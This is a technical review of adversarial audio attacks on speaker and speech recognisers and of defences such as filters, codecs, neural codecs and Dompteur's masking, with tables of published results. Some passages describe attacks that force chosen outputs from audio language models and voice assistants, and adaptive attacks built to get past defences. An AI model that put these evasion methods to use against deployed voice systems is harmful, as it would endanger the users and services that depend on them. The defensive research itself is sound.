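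The table does not show that the model is most sensitive at the highest frequencies. In another test with eight bands of equal energy, removing any one of them left a success rate of 7% to 16%. With sixteen such bands, removing the one from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz had the largest effect, but Chen, Kim and colleagues did not run a random control at that resolution and leave the question open.

The audit shows that the finished perturbation needs nearly all of its frequency bands. In a subset of 50 requests, the complete perturbation succeeded 80% of the time, and removing one of its eight bands lowered this to 28%. A tester who applied almost any filter to these recordings would therefore see a large improvement and might wrongly credit it to the choice of cutoff.

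That improvement may disappear if the attacker computes a new perturbation that avoids the removed frequencies. In a pilot with 20 requests, attacks restricted to a random half of the frequencies succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for attacks using the whole range and 25% for attacks restricted to the top band. The random halves were scattered over the spectrum, whereas a low-pass filter leaves one continuous range, so the pilot doesn't show how often an attack restricted to frequencies below 4 kHz would succeed. The audit also removed each band only from the perturbation, but a real filter would remove the speech in that band too.

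### The attacker chooses the band

Several attacks do confine themselves to frequencies that a filter has to let through. The earliest here is Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. They wanted DeepSpeech to hear a chosen phrase in music played over a loudspeaker, so they put a band-pass filter inside the attack:

x' = x + BPF(d), with a passband of 1,000 to 4,000 Hz.

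The optimiser can change d freely, but only the part between 1 and 4 kHz is added to the recording. The search also simulated 615 measured room echoes. For two pieces of music and three phrases, it found perturbations that worked in all ten playbacks, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio. A 4 kHz low-pass filter would leave these perturbations essentially intact.

The perturbations were loud, however, with SNRs from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation has almost the same power as the music. Much of that loudness was meant to keep the attack working when played in a room, so the experiment does not show how much louder a perturbation must be just because it is restricted to 1–4 kHz.

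Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, tested low-pass filters against attacks on a classifier for ten spoken words. They computed a single perturbation to add to any recording and penalised it at any frequency where the perturbed recording was more than twice as strong as the original. This pushes the perturbation's spectrum towards that of speech. For each cutoff they trained a new classifier on filtered speech, so that filtered input would not be unfamiliar to it. They also adjusted the loudness of every attack so that all succeeded about equally often without filtering.

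The speech-shaped attack succeeded at least 32% of the time at every cutoff. The success rate of the other attacks fell from 40% at a cutoff of 8 kHz to below 20%, but only at cutoffs of 500 Hz and lower, far below the highest frequencies a telephone line carries. None of the attacks was computed with knowledge of the filter. The perturbations were again audible by the standards of this field. The speech-shaped attack, for example, changed roughly a third of the classifier's correct answers at an SNR of 10 dB.

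A low-frequency attack can be quiet. *An Effective Energy Mask-Based Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (Park and Kim, 2026) restricts the perturbation to points of the STFT where the speech is strong, meaning no more than 20 dB below a peak level computed for each recording. (The paper's conclusion refers to "low-energy regions", but the algorithm does not change those.) On three speaker recognisers, the attack raised the equal error rate from 0.01–6.4% to 42–44%, at SNRs of about 34 to 38 dB. Ordinary attacks were about as effective at SNRs of 28 to 35 dB.

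They did not test a filter. But most of the strong points in speech are at low frequencies, apart from consonants such as "s", so a filter could remove little of this perturbation without also removing speech that the recogniser uses. Strong speech also makes the perturbation harder to hear, so an attacker has a reason to put it there even without a filter. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also chose its frequencies for sound quality, and its perturbations avoid both the high and the low bands.

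Tao and colleagues tested a detector that uses a plain low-pass filter. Its AUC was 0.99 to 1.00 on most existing attacks, but fell to between 0.62 and 0.76 when they simulated an attacker who knows about the filter by including an approximation of it in the attack. They describe such attacks as succeeding through the low frequencies.

Defences for image recognition had already failed this way. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attacked the four best defences from a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Each defence processed the image before passing it to several networks, at least one of them adversarially trained. Perturbations restricted to low frequencies made these defences roughly as vulnerable as undefended models. They succeeded against the winning entry as often as they would have without its processing.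 Perturbations restricted to high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies did worse, so the gain came from using low frequencies, not from searching fewer frequencies.

Restricting the perturbations to low frequencies made them visible to people at the competition's limit. An audio filter might similarly push the attacker into a range where listeners notice perturbations more easily, but this helps only when a person is listening.

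### Measure it on your own system

These results come from different models and attacks, so they can't replace a measurement on the system that needs protection. A few hundred recordings and the attacks from the attack model are enough for an initial measurement.

1. Save each perturbation as d = x' − x, with the samples exactly aligned. Include an attack that goes well past the decision boundary.
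2. Take the STFT of d and of x, and compute each band's share of the total energy, Σ|D(k)|² over the band divided by Σ|D(k)|² over the whole range. Compare the share with the band's width in hertz. Concentration requires most of the energy to lie above the planned cutoff. Contrast requires only that the SNR falls sharply there.
3. Remove one band at a time from d, add the rest to the untouched speech and record the attack's success. Repeat this with bands of equal energy, and with the same energy removed at scattered points. If the high band matters more than these controls, that is evidence for sensitivity.
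4. Filter the clean recordings with the planned cutoff and record the accuracy. This separates the harm to the speech from the harm to the attack.
5. Compute the attack again with x' = x + LP(d), where LP is the planned low-pass filter. Check the perturbation limit after filtering, because a filter can push single samples above it. Then raise the limit until the attack succeeds as often as it did without the restriction, and note the increase in decibels.

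The increase in step 5 is a first estimate of how much louder a perturbation must be to get past the filter when the attacker knows the cutoff. If the attack's success rate drops sharply in step 3 but recovers in step 5 with an extra decibel or two, the filter stops little besides adversarial recordings made before it was added.

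## Put a filter in front of a finished speaker recogniser

The easiest way to act on the high-frequency assumption is to filter each recording before it reaches the trained recogniser, which stays unchanged. Researchers took the idea from speech recognition, where the first tests were narrow. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) reports that one team tried lowering the sampling rate only against an attack that hides commands in songs, and another tried MP3 compression only against FGSM. In their 2022 comparison, Chen and colleagues tested these operations much more widely, on a speaker recogniser.

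### How each operation narrows the band

A low-pass filter replaces each sample with a weighted sum of the samples around it, with the weights chosen so that fast oscillations cancel and slow ones remain. No real filter cuts at one exact frequency, so the engineer sets two edges. Frequencies up to the passband edge pass almost unchanged, frequencies above the stopband edge almost disappear, and in between the strength falls off gradually. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) uses a loose filter with edges at 7 and 7.5 kHz, while Chen and colleagues settled on 4 and 4.5 kHz.

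A band-pass filter has a second pair of edges to set at the low end, whereas down-sampling needs only a ratio. At a ratio of 0.45, a 16 kHz recording is reduced to 7,200 samples per second, which cannot represent frequencies above 3.6 kHz. The software then interpolates back to 16 kHz, because the recogniser expects that rate. The effect is much like that of a low-pass filter at 3.6 kHz.

Lossy codecs are designed to reduce the bit rate, and they narrow the band only as a side effect. Uncompressed speech at 16 kHz takes 256 kilobits per second (kbps), while AMR at its lowest setting here takes 6.6 kbps. A speech codec such as AMR represents each short stretch of sound with a few parameters, while MP3 and AAC use few or no bits for the parts that a listener would hardly notice. At low bit rates, codecs often drop the highest frequencies, but they also store the rest more coarsely, which a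 filter does not do. The user sets either a constant bit rate or a quality level, which lets the bit rate vary with the sound.

The table gives the settings that Chen and colleagues chose and the recogniser's accuracy on ordinary speech.

| Operation | Setting | Accuracy on ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% |
| Low-pass filter | Passes up to 4 kHz, stops from 4.5 kHz | 96.9% |
| Band-pass filter | Passes 300 Hz to 4 kHz, stops below 150 Hz and above 6 kHz | 91.0% |
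| Down-sampling | Ratio 0.45 | 91.8% |
| AMR | 6.6 kbps | 96.8% |
| Speex | 11 kbps | 93.8% |
| Opus | 8 kbps | 88.6% |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 24 kbps | 96.4% |
| AAC, constant bit rate | 15 kbps | 92.7% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | Quality 4 | 99.6% |
| AAC, variable bit rate | Quality 1 | 99.8% |

The drop in accuracy from 99.8% to 96.9% means about fifteen times as many errors, 31 per thousand recordings instead of 2. With the band-pass filter, the recogniser makes 90 errors per thousand, even though this filter keeps more of the high frequencies than the low-pass filter does. Most of the extra errors therefore probably come from the low frequencies, where the band-pass filter weakens or removes the basic pitch of most adult voices.

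### The 2022 test

Chen and colleagues used the Gaussian-mixture recogniser described earlier, a ready-made model from the Kaldi toolkit, and did not retrain it for any of the defences. They enrolled ten speakers with ten recordings each and tested on 100 further recordings per speaker, averaging 4.3 seconds, from a collection of audiobooks.

They put 22 transformations in front of the recogniser, one at a time. These were the three band-limiting operations, the seven codec settings in the table, four operations on the samples (rounding, adding noise, mean smoothing and median smoothing), and eight versions of a method that merges similar frames of the computed features.

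The 22 attack settings came from seven attacks. Four are white-box: FGSM, PGD with six different numbers of steps from 10 to 100, the same six with the Carlini-Wagner loss instead of the usual one, and the Carlini-Wagner attack itself with six confidence margins. The other three, FAKEBOB, SirenAttack and Kenansville, are black-box. SirenAttack moves a swarm of candidate perturbations towards the best ones found so far. Kenansville breaks the speech into components and rebuilds it without some of them. The gradient and score-based attacks, except for the Carlini-Wagner attack itself, could change each sample by at most 0.002. None of the attacks was adapted to the defence. Chen and colleagues saved every perturbed recording as an ordinary 16-bit file before testing it, so that no attack could benefit from changes too small for the file to store.

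| Attack | None | Low-pass | Band-pass | Down-sampling | AMR | Rounding | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.8% | 96.9% | 91.0% | 91.8% | 96.8% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| FGSM | 42.3% | 59.8% | 51.4% | 57.2% | 67.4% | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| PGD, range over six settings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1–0.3% | 6.4–15.9% | 55.4–67.2% | 75.6–81.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 6.5% | 84.6% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 94.8% | 86.8% | 89.1% |
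| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 20 | 0% | 22.2% | 21.2% | 39.3% | 67.2% | 84.9% | 88.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 24.6% | 49.9% | 78.5% |
| FAKEBOB | 19.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 67.3% | 94.2% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| SirenAttack | 18.7% | 81.5% | 76.8% | 66.8% | 93.6% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| Kenansville | 8.0% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 20.2% | 22.9% | 31.7% | 40.6% |

Each figure is the share of recordings that the recogniser still attributed to the right speaker. PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss gave nearly the same results as ordinary PGD, so the table leaves it out. With those runs included, the low-pass filter scored 0% in 13 of the 22 settings.

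AMR reduces accuracy on ordinary speech about as much as the low-pass filter does, and it defends better against every attack. The bit rates in the study belong to the wideband version of AMR, which keeps frequencies up to about 7 kHz, whereas the filter keeps them only up to 4 kHz. This suggests that AMR disturbs the perturbation more by encoding the sound coarsely than by removing high frequencies.

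The difference between constant and variable bit rates supports the same conclusion. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 10, accuracy was 71.8% with constant-rate AAC and 5.9% with variable-rate AAC. A variable bit rate keeps the sound closer to the original, so it also preserves more of the perturbation.

Rounding and added noise, which act at all frequencies, did best against strong attacks. Chen and colleagues rounded each sample to a multiple of 512 on the scale that ends at 32,768, a step nearly eight times the attacker's limit. They added noise at an SNR of 16 dB, giving it roughly thirty times the power of the PGD perturbations. The first row of the table shows the drawback of such large changes.

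No defence did well against Kenansville. This attack removes parts of the speech, so there is no added sound to filter out.

Chen and colleagues tuned each defence against FGSM, which they considered the weakest attack. For the low-pass filter, they varied only the stopband edge and the passband always reached 4 kHz, so their results do not show how a 2 kHz cutoff would perform. However, down-sampling to 3.6 kHz lowered accuracy on ordinary speech by 8 points and added almost no protection against PGD.

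### Why weak attacks fail and strong ones survive

A filter multiplies the speech and the perturbation by the same factor at any given frequency, so it does not change the SNR at the frequencies it passes. It helps only by removing the part of the perturbation above the cutoff.

That can be enough to undo an attack that stops at the decision boundary, but not one that goes well past it. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy with the low-pass filter is 84.6% at a confidence margin κ of 0, 78.2% at 2, 71.7% at 5, 59.7% at 10, 22.2% at 20 and 0% at 50. Ten-step PGD is close to the κ = 50 case because it gives the wrong speaker almost as large a lead. FGSM makes a louder perturbation than PGD but gives the wrong speaker a lead of only 1.7, and the filter recovers some accuracy.

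Mean smoothing, the other simple defence in the 2022 comparison, is an extreme case of the same thing. Averaging 17 neighbouring samples acts as a crude low-pass filter, which weakens a 4 kHz tone by about 25 dB and cancels a 941 Hz tone completely. Yet the smoothing hardly affected the recogniser's accuracy, either on ordinary speech or under PGD, probably because of how this recogniser computes its features. The recogniser takes logarithms, which turn a fixed filter's effect on each band into a constant, and then subtracts each feature's average over the recording, which removes the constant. This subtraction restores the perturbation along with the balance of the speech.

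Distance from the boundary only partly explains how many recordings the filter recovers. FAKEBOB stops even closer to the boundary than Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, but the low-pass filter recovers far fewer of its recordings (54.3% correct, against 84.6% for Carlini-Wagner). FAKEBOB's perturbation has about 140 times the power, so a lot of noise remains below 4 kHz after filtering, which may be enough by itself to cause recognition errors.

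Chen and colleagues also tested whether PGD's success depended on its step size by repeating the attack with more, smaller steps. With 100 very small steps, AMR's accuracy rose to 48.7%, probably because few samples then reached the 0.002 limit, which made the perturbation weaker. The low-pass filter's accuracy never exceeded 3.8%. None of these attackers took the filter into account, and it did even worse against those who did.

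### Attacks confined to the top of the range

A filter works when the whole perturbation lies above its cutoff. Some attackers put it there because people hear the highest frequencies poorly.

A perturbation placed between 7 and 8 kHz is easy to counter. When equipment records audio at 16 kHz, the filter it applies before sampling cannot cut off sharply at 8 kHz, so it starts lower. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari et al., 2021) puts the practical limit at about 7 kHz, or 3.5 kHz for telephone audio sampled at 8 kHz. A genuine recording should therefore contain little between 7 and 8 kHz, and removing that band should barely affect it.

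They tested this with an attack designed for speech recognisers, which they used against a network that identifies speakers from spectrograms. The attack is a genetic algorithm that makes many random variations of a recording, keeps those that mislead the system most, and varies them again. It perturbs only frequencies between 7 and 8 kHz. After 1,000 rounds on 150 recordings, the network's accuracy was 31.3% without a filter, 79.3% with a 7 kHz filter and 92% with a 6.5 kHz filter.

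The 7 kHz filter still left a loss of about 15 percentage points. A likely cause is that a real filter cuts off gradually, so it lets through some of the sound just above its cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 6.5 kHz puts the whole attack band further into the range the filter suppresses. The cutoff should therefore be some way below the band to be blocked.

The attacker in this test did not know about the filter. One who did could move the perturbation below 6.5 kHz, though listeners would be more likely to hear it there. A 6.5 kHz filter reduces a perturbation spread evenly across the whole range by only 0.9 dB. The filter takes little compute and is a precaution against attacks concentrated above 6.5 kHz, but it has almost no effect on ordinary PGD.

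### Neural codecs as a defence

A neural audio codec uses one network to turn a recording into a sequence of vectors and another to turn the vectors back into sound. In between, it replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. A second codebook approximates the error left by the first, a third approximates the remaining error, and so on, so using more codebooks brings the output closer to the input. A small perturbation may not change which entry is nearest, in which case this step removes it. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (2024) reports that the step does ignore small perturbations, and uses the effect to detect attacks.

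*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three neural codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, in front of two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. It compared them with Opus at about the same bit rate (4.5 kbps) and with MP3 at 8 kbps, the lowest MP3 allows. Both attacks were untargeted. The first was ordinary PGD, which ignores the codec. The second ran every trial recording through the codec but computed the gradient as if the codec returned its input unchanged. The table gives word error rates, so lower is better. Without a codec, the rates on ordinary speech are 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for wav2vec 2.0.

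| Defence | Whisper, codec ignored, limit 0.001 | wav2vec 2.0, same attack | Whisper, approximate gradient, limit 0.005 | wav2vec 2.0, same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% | – | – |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% | 59.2% | 21.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 5.2% |

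The neural codecs remove most of the damage from the attack computed without the codec. MP3 and Opus help Whisper, but wav2vec 2.0 does worse with them than with no defence, because at these bit rates they damage the speech more than the perturbation does.

The Whisper results under the second attack look too good. That attacker knew about the codec and could change each sample five times as much, yet caused fewer errors with all three neural codecs. Those advantages should not make an attacker do worse, so the attack itself must have gone wrong. Prescott and colleagues confirmed this by tracking the attack, which barely improved as it ran. The choice of the nearest entry jumps from one value to another, and a gradient that ignores these jumps does not reliably show how to improve the attack.

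Prescott and colleagues therefore built a third attack. During the search, it replaces the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all the entries that favours closer ones, and gradually sharpens the weights until the average approaches the real choice. The final test still uses the unmodified codec. This attack generally caused the most errors of the three, with the largest increases when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had looked best under ordinary PGD, because it removed much of the perturbation without damaging the speech too badly, but most of that advantage disappeared under the third attack. They did not tune this attack for each codec, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

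*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that EnCodec stopped nearly all attempts to make an audio language model produce a chosen phrase, but warns that an attacker who knows about the codec could adapt to it.

### Tests on newer speaker models

The 2022 figures are for a design that neural networks have since replaced. Two later studies used ECAPA-TDNN, a common neural network for speaker verification. Both report the equal error rate, which can exceed 50% under attack because impostors may score higher than the real speakers.

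Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked a speaker verifier with an iterated version of FGSM that carries over momentum from earlier steps. For male speakers, the attack raised the equal error rate from 1.2% to 56.7%. The rate fell to 38.7% with median smoothing, 21.6% with AAC compression, 18.5% with rounding and 13.0% with added noise at an SNR of 25 dB. These are large improvements, but even the lowest rate is more than ten times the normal one, which is too high to be much use to a bank. Of the four filters, AAC harmed sound quality the most, lowering a standard quality score from 3.64 to 3.08 on a scale that ends at 4.5.

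The same recordings did less damage to a second verifier that they weren't designed to attack. They raised its equal error rate to 18.0%, and AAC lowered it to 8.4%. Testing only on this second verifier would make AAC look much more effective.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, attacked ECAPA-TDNN and three other recent networks. Without an attack, the four have equal error rates between 0.2% and 1.25%. The attacker could change each sample by at most 30 steps out of 32,768, or about 0.0009, which is less than half the limit of the 2022 test. After 200 iterations, the equal error rate was around 80% in most cases. Better accuracy on ordinary speech has therefore not made the newer models robust. On ECAPA-TDNN, the momentum attack raised the equal error rate to 26.7% after 10 iterations, 69.4% after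 50 and 81.2% after 200.

They also tried neural codecs, one of which, AcademiCodec, cut FAKEBOB's success rate from 76.6% to 2.4%. That is impressive, but FAKEBOB stops optimising as soon as it succeeds, and AMR had already done well against it in 2022 while failing against PGD.

Neither study tests a plain low-pass filter, so the 0% against PGD comes only from the older model, but the reason for it probably still applies. The four networks that Bai and colleagues attacked take 80 filter-bank features as input. If these follow the usual mel scale, about 60 of them lie below 4 kHz, where a filter with that cutoff leaves the perturbation intact. A test of this should run the attack for at least 200 iterations, because a ten-step test on these models stops long before the attack reaches full strength.

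## Retrain the recogniser on a restricted band

A recogniser trained on the whole range up to 8 kHz learns to combine evidence from all of it, so it does worse when a filter removes part of that range, even if the words are still clear. If engineers filter the training recordings in the same way and retrain the network, it learns to rely on the frequencies that remain. The same cutoff then reduces accuracy less, so the defender can use a tighter one.

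*How Private is Low-Frequency Speech Audio in the Wild?* (Liu, Vunderink and colleagues, 2024) ran a small test of OpenAI's Whisper on clean speech sampled at 800 Hz or less, which contains nothing above 400 Hz. The word error rate was over 97.5%, and the paper left open whether fine-tuning could lower it. *Prosody-to-Text* (Porteš and Horák, 2026) later fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper on 750,000 clips, keeping only the mel bands below about 450 Hz. Its word error rate was 36.7%, compared with 100.1% for a larger Whisper without fine-tuning. On voice acting from a television series, which was unlike the training material, the rates were 60.0% and 113.8%. A 450 Hz cutoff is far too low for a defence, but the low frequencies clearly hold much more usable information than a model extracts without fine-tuning.

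### How Dompteur restricts the input

Eisenhofer and colleagues built Dompteur on the Kaldi toolkit. It combines retraining with a band-pass filter and a mask based on human hearing. They assume a white-box attacker who wants a particular transcript and may change the recording without limit. No defence can stop such an attacker completely, so they designed Dompteur to make successful attacks audible.

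The band-pass filter sets all frequencies outside a chosen band to zero. The mask works inside the band and removes sounds that a listener would not notice. A loud tone hides quieter tones at nearby frequencies, and a loud sound also hides quieter ones just after it and, to a lesser extent, just before it. The MPEG-1 audio standard includes a model of these effects, which gives a hearing threshold for every frequency at every moment. Attackers had already used such thresholds to hide perturbations. Dompteur uses them to delete whatever lies below:

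M(n, k) = 0 if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise.

Here S is the strength of the recording in frame n at frequency k, H is the hearing threshold at that point, and Φ sets the strength of the mask in decibels. The system multiplies the spectrum by M before passing it on. With Φ = 0, it deletes only sounds that are inaudible according to the model. With Φ = 12, it also deletes any sound less than 12 dB above the threshold, so a sound needs about 16 times the power of a barely audible one to get through.

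Eisenhofer and colleagues trained each version from scratch on 81 hours of sentences from the Wall Street Journal and tested it on 333 other sentences. Masking the input of an unmodified Kaldi recogniser at Φ = 0 raised its word error rate from 5.90% to 8.74%. After retraining with the mask and a band-pass filter, the rate was 6.10%. It rose only to 6.33% when the retrained model was tested without the mask, so the model depended little on the sounds that the mask removes.

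### The band-pass filter alone

With a band from 200 to 7,000 Hz and no mask, the word error rate fell from 5.90% to 5.55%, or about one fewer error per 300 words. Part of this improvement may be luck, because the researchers tried many bands, trained three models for each and reported the best result on the test set. Still, the table shows that with retraining, even a fairly narrow band kept the word error rate acceptably low.

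They then attacked several of these models with 20 recordings each, using an attack that took the filter into account. The last column gives the SNR averaged over 16-millisecond segments, for successful attacks only.

| Band | Word error rate, ordinary speech | Successful attacks | SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–7,000 Hz | 5.90% | 18 of 20 | 7.82 |
| 300–5,000 Hz | 5.94% | 18 of 20 | 7.55 |
| 300–3,000 Hz | 6.40% | 11 of 20 | 7.27 |
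| 500–7,000 Hz | 6.50% | 20 of 20 | 8.45 |
| 500–5,000 Hz | 6.33% | 17 of 20 | 7.90 |
| 500–3,000 Hz | 7.09% | 12 of 20 | 7.39 |

Lowering the upper limit from 7,000 to 3,000 Hz removed more than half of the band, but successful perturbations became only about 0.5 to 1 dB louder because the attacker moved them into the remaining frequencies.

The narrow bands made attacks fail more often. But these attacks ran for at most 1,000 steps, half the limit used in the tests of the mask, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

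### The mask does most of the work

For the main test, Eisenhofer and colleagues kept the band at 200 to 7,000 Hz and varied only the strength of the mask. The attacker tried to turn each of 50 recordings, about five seconds long, into "send secret financial report". The researchers ran the attack on each recording with four step sizes and kept the quietest successful result.

| System | Successful attacks | SNR (dB) |
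|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 50 of 50 | 5.80 |
| Unmodified Kaldi, perturbation hidden below the hearing threshold | 37 of 50 | 8.71 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.36 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 of 50 | 0.85 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.71 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.14 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.62 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 2 of 50 | −13.71 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

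The band was the same throughout, so the mask caused the drop from 50 successes to none. At Φ = 0, every attack still worked, with perturbations only 2.4 dB louder than on unmodified Kaldi. The protection becomes strong when the mask also deletes sounds that people can hear, but this raises the word error rate on ordinary speech. At Φ = 14, that rate was 7.83%, about a third higher than with unmodified Kaldi.

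The paper's headline result is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This figure is the difference between 8.71 dB for hidden perturbations and −15.62 dB at Φ = 12, so it rests on just two successful attacks. The zero success rate at Φ = 14 is also less certain than it looks, because an attack with a true success rate of 5% would still fail in all 50 attempts in about one test in thirteen.

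The attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. It calculates the gradient through the mask by multiplying by M, so any sound that the mask has deleted gets a gradient of zero, even when making that sound louder would bring it back. Larger steps helped a lot. At Φ = 6, the attack succeeded 10 times with the smallest step size and 43 times with the largest. Eisenhofer and colleagues found that the attack had stopped improving within 2,000 steps, but they do not rule out a better attack.

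Attackers can also use audio other than speech as the carrier. With Φ = 12, the attack succeeded on 5 of 50 recordings of birdsong and 3 of 50 of music. With Φ = 0, the mask gave no protection for music, as all 50 attacks succeeded with perturbations about 3 dB quieter than those on unmodified Kaldi.

### Can people hear the attacks?

Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people online to test whether the added noise was noticeable. The listeners rated the sound quality of six recordings, two each of speech, music and birdsong, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each recording came in six versions: the original, a hidden attack on unmodified Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12, and a deliberately noisier version for comparison. Listeners could easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from both the original and the attack on Kaldi. Differences between versions accounted for about 77% of the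 variance in the ratings, but this figure includes the original and the deliberately noisy version, which were bound to get very different scores.

These listeners judged quality and could compare each recording with the original. Someone who hears a noisy recording once might blame a bad connection. The test also didn't measure whether anyone could make out the hidden command. Audibility helps most with a voice assistant in an occupied room, and not at all in an automated bank login.

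### Slow features and a 7 kHz filter

*Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* instead restricts the input to features that change slowly, on the assumption that perturbations tend to change quickly. It uses slow feature analysis, which finds the combination of samples that changes most slowly over time. The computation has five steps.

1. Take each pair of neighbouring samples, x₀ and x₁.
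2. Expand the pair into five values: x₀, x₁, x₀², x₀x₁ and x₁².
3. Rescale these so that they have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation with each other.
4. Calculate how much each value changes from one moment to the next.
5. Find the weighted sum whose changes have the smallest variance, and use it as the new signal.

The rescaling rules out the trivial answer, a constant signal. Without the squares and products, the slowest combination for speech would be the average of the two samples, a gentle low-pass filter that weakens a 4 kHz tone by 3 dB and a 7 kHz tone by 14 dB.

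The experiment used a small recogniser for spoken digits, trained five times for each kind of processing. The attacker used PGD to make the recogniser output a chosen sequence of one to five digits. The last two columns of the table give the transcript's error rate measured against the attacker's target, so a higher rate is better for the defender.

| Processing in training | Error on ordinary speech, with the same processing | Error against the target, recording unprocessed | Error against the target, recording processed |
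|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79% | 10.5% | – |
| 7 kHz low-pass filter | 0.80% | 11.8% | 44.3% |
| Slow features | 2.28% | 12.7% | 43.5% |
| Both | 2.21% | 10.0% | 94.1% |

Retraining alone gave almost no protection, since the retrained models were about as easy to attack as the original when given unfiltered recordings. A model that works without high frequencies can still respond to perturbations in them, so the filter has to stay in place after retraining.

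The 94.1% is impressive, but the attack did not account for the processing. The transcript can also be wrong even when the attack misses its target. In one example, the speaker says "five seven", the attacker wants "eight six five", and the recogniser returns "five five" after either kind of processing.

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, who devised this defence, later wrote in *DistriBlock* (2023) that low-pass filtering and slow feature analysis become less effective once the attacker includes them in the attack. They kept the 7 kHz filter, with a noise-removal step, only to help detect noisy attacks.

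### Masking in newer speech recognisers

In *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, Shah and Raj (2024) used masked speech to train newer networks that don't have Kaldi's separate stages. Their FreqMask features set every frequency below the hearing threshold to zero, much like Dompteur at Φ = 0. On one network, this raised the word error rate from 5.25% with ordinary mel features to 5.71%.

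They then ran a targeted attack that hides its perturbation below the hearing threshold. The average SNR was 21.3 dB with mel features and 10.8 dB with FreqMask, so the attacker had to add much more noise. FreqMask also drops the mel filter bank, and a plain spectrum with no mask gave an SNR of 15.0 dB, so the mask itself may account for only about 4 dB of the drop. Shah and Raj also suspect that the mask's abrupt on-off decisions make the gradient misleading, which may also affect the attack on Dompteur.

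The other design, DoGSpec, avoids the on-off decisions. From each frequency band it subtracts a wider version of the same band, so energy at neighbouring frequencies weakens the response, as happens in human hearing. The word error rate on ordinary speech was 5.27%, almost the same as with mel features. The attack produced every target phrase exactly, so there is no sign that misleading gradients hindered it, but it needed a perturbation loud enough to lower the SNR to 8.6 dB. This is better evidence of real protection than a failed attack would be, although the test covered only ten recordings.

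The hearing threshold can also shape the noise used in training. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) trained a voice assistant that listens and speaks at the same time. They added noise that followed the hearing threshold to the recordings, and also added noise to the model's internal representation of the sound. The finished model runs without a mask or filter. An attacker who knew the defence could force a chosen response in 8.3% of trials, down from 91.7%, while the word error rate rose only from 7.4% to 7.7%. But the attacker had to keep the perturbation below the hearing threshold, so these figures do not measure how well the model withstands the audible attacks that Dompteur faced.

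### The high bands also carry the speaker's identity

A narrow band might harm speaker recognition more. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise 100 English speakers from one frequency band at a time. Accuracy was 92.1% with the 1–4 kHz band and 89.3% with the 4–8 kHz band. It was still 50.1% with the 20–24 kHz band, which audio sampled at 16 kHz cannot contain. Consonants may explain part of this. *Speaker Recognition for Children's Speech* (2016) found that one of the two most useful bands contained high-frequency sounds such as "s" and "f".

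But a band can carry a lot of information about the speaker and still be dispensable, because lower bands may carry much of it too. Cai and Li (2020), in *A Unified Deep Speaker Embedding Framework for Mixed-Bandwidth Speech Data*, measured how a speaker verifier performs without the band from 4 to 8 kHz. They trained it on recordings of 1,211 celebrities and tested it on 40 others.

| Band in training | Band in the test | Equal error rate |
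|---|---|---|
| 0–8 kHz | 0–8 kHz | 4.35% |
| 0–8 kHz | 0–4 kHz | 8.82% |
| 0–4 kHz | 0–4 kHz | 4.92% |
| Both | 0–4 kHz | 4.37% |
| Both | 0–8 kHz | 4.07% |

Removing the upper half of the frequency range doubled the error rate of the already trained verifier, but retraining reversed almost all of the increase. Training one network on both the full and the restricted version of every recording worked best. These results depend on leaving the mel bands where they were and dropping the 16 highest of the 64. When Cai and Li instead spread all 64 bands over 0 to 4 kHz, the already trained verifier's error rate rose to 20.13%.

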